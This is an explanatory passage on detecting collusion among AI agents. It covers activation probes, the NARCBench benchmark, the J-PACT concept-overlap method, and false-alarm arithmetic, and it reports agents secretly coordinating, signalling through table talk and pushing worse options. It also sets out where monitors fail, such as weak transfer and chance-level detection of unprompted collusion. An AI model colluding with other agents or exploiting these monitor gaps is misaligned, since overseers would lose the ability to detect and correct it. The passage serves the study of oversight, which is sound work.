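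Planted faults measure how often checkers fail, but not why. The client can learn more by showing a checker the same faults and attributing them to different agents. Suppose a checker catches 45 of 50 faults when told a stranger did the work, and 20 of 50 when told its usual partner did. A blind spot can't explain the difference, because the faults are identical. The checker may have a deal with its partner, or it may trust the partner too much. Either way, the client has a good reason to use a different checker, but not to accuse anyone of collusion. If the checker catches equally many faults in both cases, the client learns only that it treats the two agents alike on faults of this kind.

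### Looking inside the models

A developer who runs the agents can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The developer records activations from agents known to be colluding and agents known to be honest, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Training gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for colluding agents and low for honest ones. The developer can then use this sum as a suspicion score for new agents.

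Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark first released in April 2026, to test probes on groups of agents. In its main set of scenarios, Core, four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half the runs, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel to plan in. The monitor gives each agent a score and combines the four scores. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, one method takes the highest, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 1.9. Rose and colleagues tried five methods, and none was best everywhere.

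They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two colluding runs score 5 and 3 and two honest runs score 4 and 1, the colluding run scores higher in three of the four colluding-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

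The best method for each of four open models had an AUROC of 1.00 on Core and, without further training, 0.99 or 1.00 on Stego, a card game in which one player secretly signals the count to another through table talk. A Claude model that read the public conversation caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs of Stego, even after seeing examples of collusion from Core.

The probes did less well on Transfer, a set of six other tasks that includes code review and stock picking. The best method for each model scored between 0.72 and 0.93. On one task, a software release pipeline, taking the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, meaning that honest runs were usually rated as more suspicious than colluding ones. With eight agents instead of four, two of them colluding, that model's best result on Transfer fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

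### Concepts that only two agents share

Probes need labelled examples of collusion, which a developer won't have for a scheme nobody anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, try to do without such examples by using a technique that translates a model's activations partway through its processing into words it is disposed to say. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse active just before they replied. Such words were also active in 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions.

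Agents working together always have some concepts in common, so sharing alone is not a sign of collusion. The detection method, J-PACT, instead measures what two agents share with each other beyond what they share with the rest of the group. Let z be the share of an agent's active concepts, by weight, that one concept accounts for. For agents A and B, the overlap on that concept is

g(A, B) = √(z_A × z_B).

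J-PACT subtracts these two agents' average overlap with outsiders from their overlap with each other, and counts a negative result as 0. If "mislead" makes up 9% of A's concepts, 4% of B's and none of anyone else's, the pair's overlap is 0.06 and nothing is subtracted. If "patient" makes up 5% of every agent's concepts, the overlap is 0.05 for all pairs and the result is 0. The method averages each pair's results over concepts and rounds, and the highest average is the run's score.

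| Method and model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PACT, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.838 | 0.444 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT, Qwen3-32B | 0.984 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.992 | 0.528 | 0.962 |
| J-PACT, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.871 | 0.546 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT, average | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Labelled probes, average | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

These AUROC figures are impressive for a method that used no labelled examples, except on Transfer, where it is close to guessing. Agents in the Transfer tasks have different jobs, so two honest reviewers may share concepts that a programmer doesn't, which is the identification problem again. The method also had only one message per agent on Transfer. On Core, its average AUROC rose from 0.78 with one round to 0.92 with three.

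In these detection tests, the four models read transcripts that NARCBench's agents had already produced. The figures therefore show how a model responds to a colluder's instructions and messages, not what happens inside a model as it decides to collude.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues tested whether their probes would work without such instructions, using a task in which two agents accept or reject each other's work. A limit on message length stops the agents from sending enough for the work to be checked properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds.

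Three of Rose and colleagues' five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The other two scored 0.64 and 0.73. Only two of the 229 cases contained any stated reasoning about colluding, and the researchers don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. If many of the agents just judged badly, a probe for collusion should miss those cases.

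Mohsin and Rahman's own probe scored 0.50 when they tested it on other runs of the same task. A simple program that counted words scored 0.89, because the agents in those runs discussed the collusion openly. Probes trained on instructed collusion therefore generalize weakly at best, and reading the messages sometimes works better.

### Instructions or decisions?

The probes may detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do it. In NARCBench, every colluder has such an instruction and no honest agent does, so a probe that detects either one would separate the two groups. This is also true of Transfer and Stego, so success on new tasks doesn't show which one the probes detect.

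Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received an instruction to collude and refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, AcMAS, is designed to flag agents whose activations differ from normal. A version of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined, which the probe could have learned to recognise. When they removed the instructions, the note and the private messages from what the model read, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80 on the code-review task and with two other models. Some of the fall may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. But the probe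 also flagged 59% of runs in which agents had the instruction but neither declined it nor acted on it.

Scoring a run after the vote can also inflate a monitor's results, because the monitor can detect successful collusion from the outcome. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but catches nothing before it. For two language models that judged the public conversation, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. A fair test therefore scores every attempt, including failures, before the outcome is known.

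Comparisons between probes and monitors that read messages can also mislead. In 57% of attempts on the committee task, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so the public record contained little evidence. Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from each agent's stated position in every round. With false alarms on 1% of honest runs, it caught 5% of attempts, compared with 86% for their probe. Much of that gap comes from the probe's access to the effects of a private instruction, rather than from careless reading of the messages.

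Detection still shows some promise. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction, let each decide whether to follow it, and trained a probe on their choices. On new scenarios, the probe separated agents that colluded from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. With the instructions removed, the AUROC was 0.73. But at a false alarm rate of 1% on honest runs, the probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts, and its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

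In another test, the researchers trained a collusive goal into the model, so no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original alarm threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on choices flagged no honest runs, but it detected only 14% of colluding ones. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have picked up traces of the training text instead of the goal. The results still suggest that probes could help when a developer can't see where a goal came from, for example after someone has tampered with an agent.

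### False alarms when collusion is rare

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs and agents collude on 10 of them. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs, but at most 10 colluding ones. The table applies Mohsin and Rahman's committee results to this company.

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Colluding jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Alarms that are correct |
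|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' method | 1% | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| Trained on agents' choices | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Trained with refusers | 1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| Trained on agents' choices | 0.1% | 2.4 | 10 | 19% |
| Trained with refusers | 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% |

The probe trained with refusers has an AUROC of 0.99, yet at a 1% false-alarm rate more than nine in ten of its alarms are wrong. The odds of collusion after an alarm are

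prior odds × (share of colluding jobs flagged ÷ share of honest jobs flagged).

Here the odds of collusion after an alarm are 1/999 × 0.86/0.01, or about 0.09. Chassang and Ortner put the usual civil standard at odds of 1 (guilt is more likely than not) and the criminal standard at roughly 10. To reach even odds, an alarm would have to be 999 times as likely on a colluding job as on an honest one, and none of the probes in the table achieves that.

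The alarms are much more useful for deciding what to inspect. If the company rechecked the roughly 109 jobs that this probe flags, it would find 8 or 9 of the 10 colluding ones, whereas 109 jobs picked at random would contain about 0.1. It could then repeat the work or plant known faults for the agents involved. A second test helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, which is unlikely if both tests respond to the same private instruction.

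A monitor can also gather evidence over many rounds. Rose and colleagues describe a running score that starts at 1. Each round, the monitor multiplies the score by a number that averages at most 1 if nobody is colluding, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that an honest group's score reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor watches. They have not yet tested the method at scale, and the guarantee requires knowing how honest agents behave.

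That knowledge may not carry over from one job to another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe from committees to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%, and moving the probe the other way produced 4%. At 4%, the company would have about 400 false alarms instead of 100. It can reset the threshold if it has work from the new task that it knows to be honest. Resetting the threshold doesn't help with collusion that the probe can't detect. If a probe does no better than chance on unprompted collusion, a flagged job is no more likely to involve such collusion than any other.
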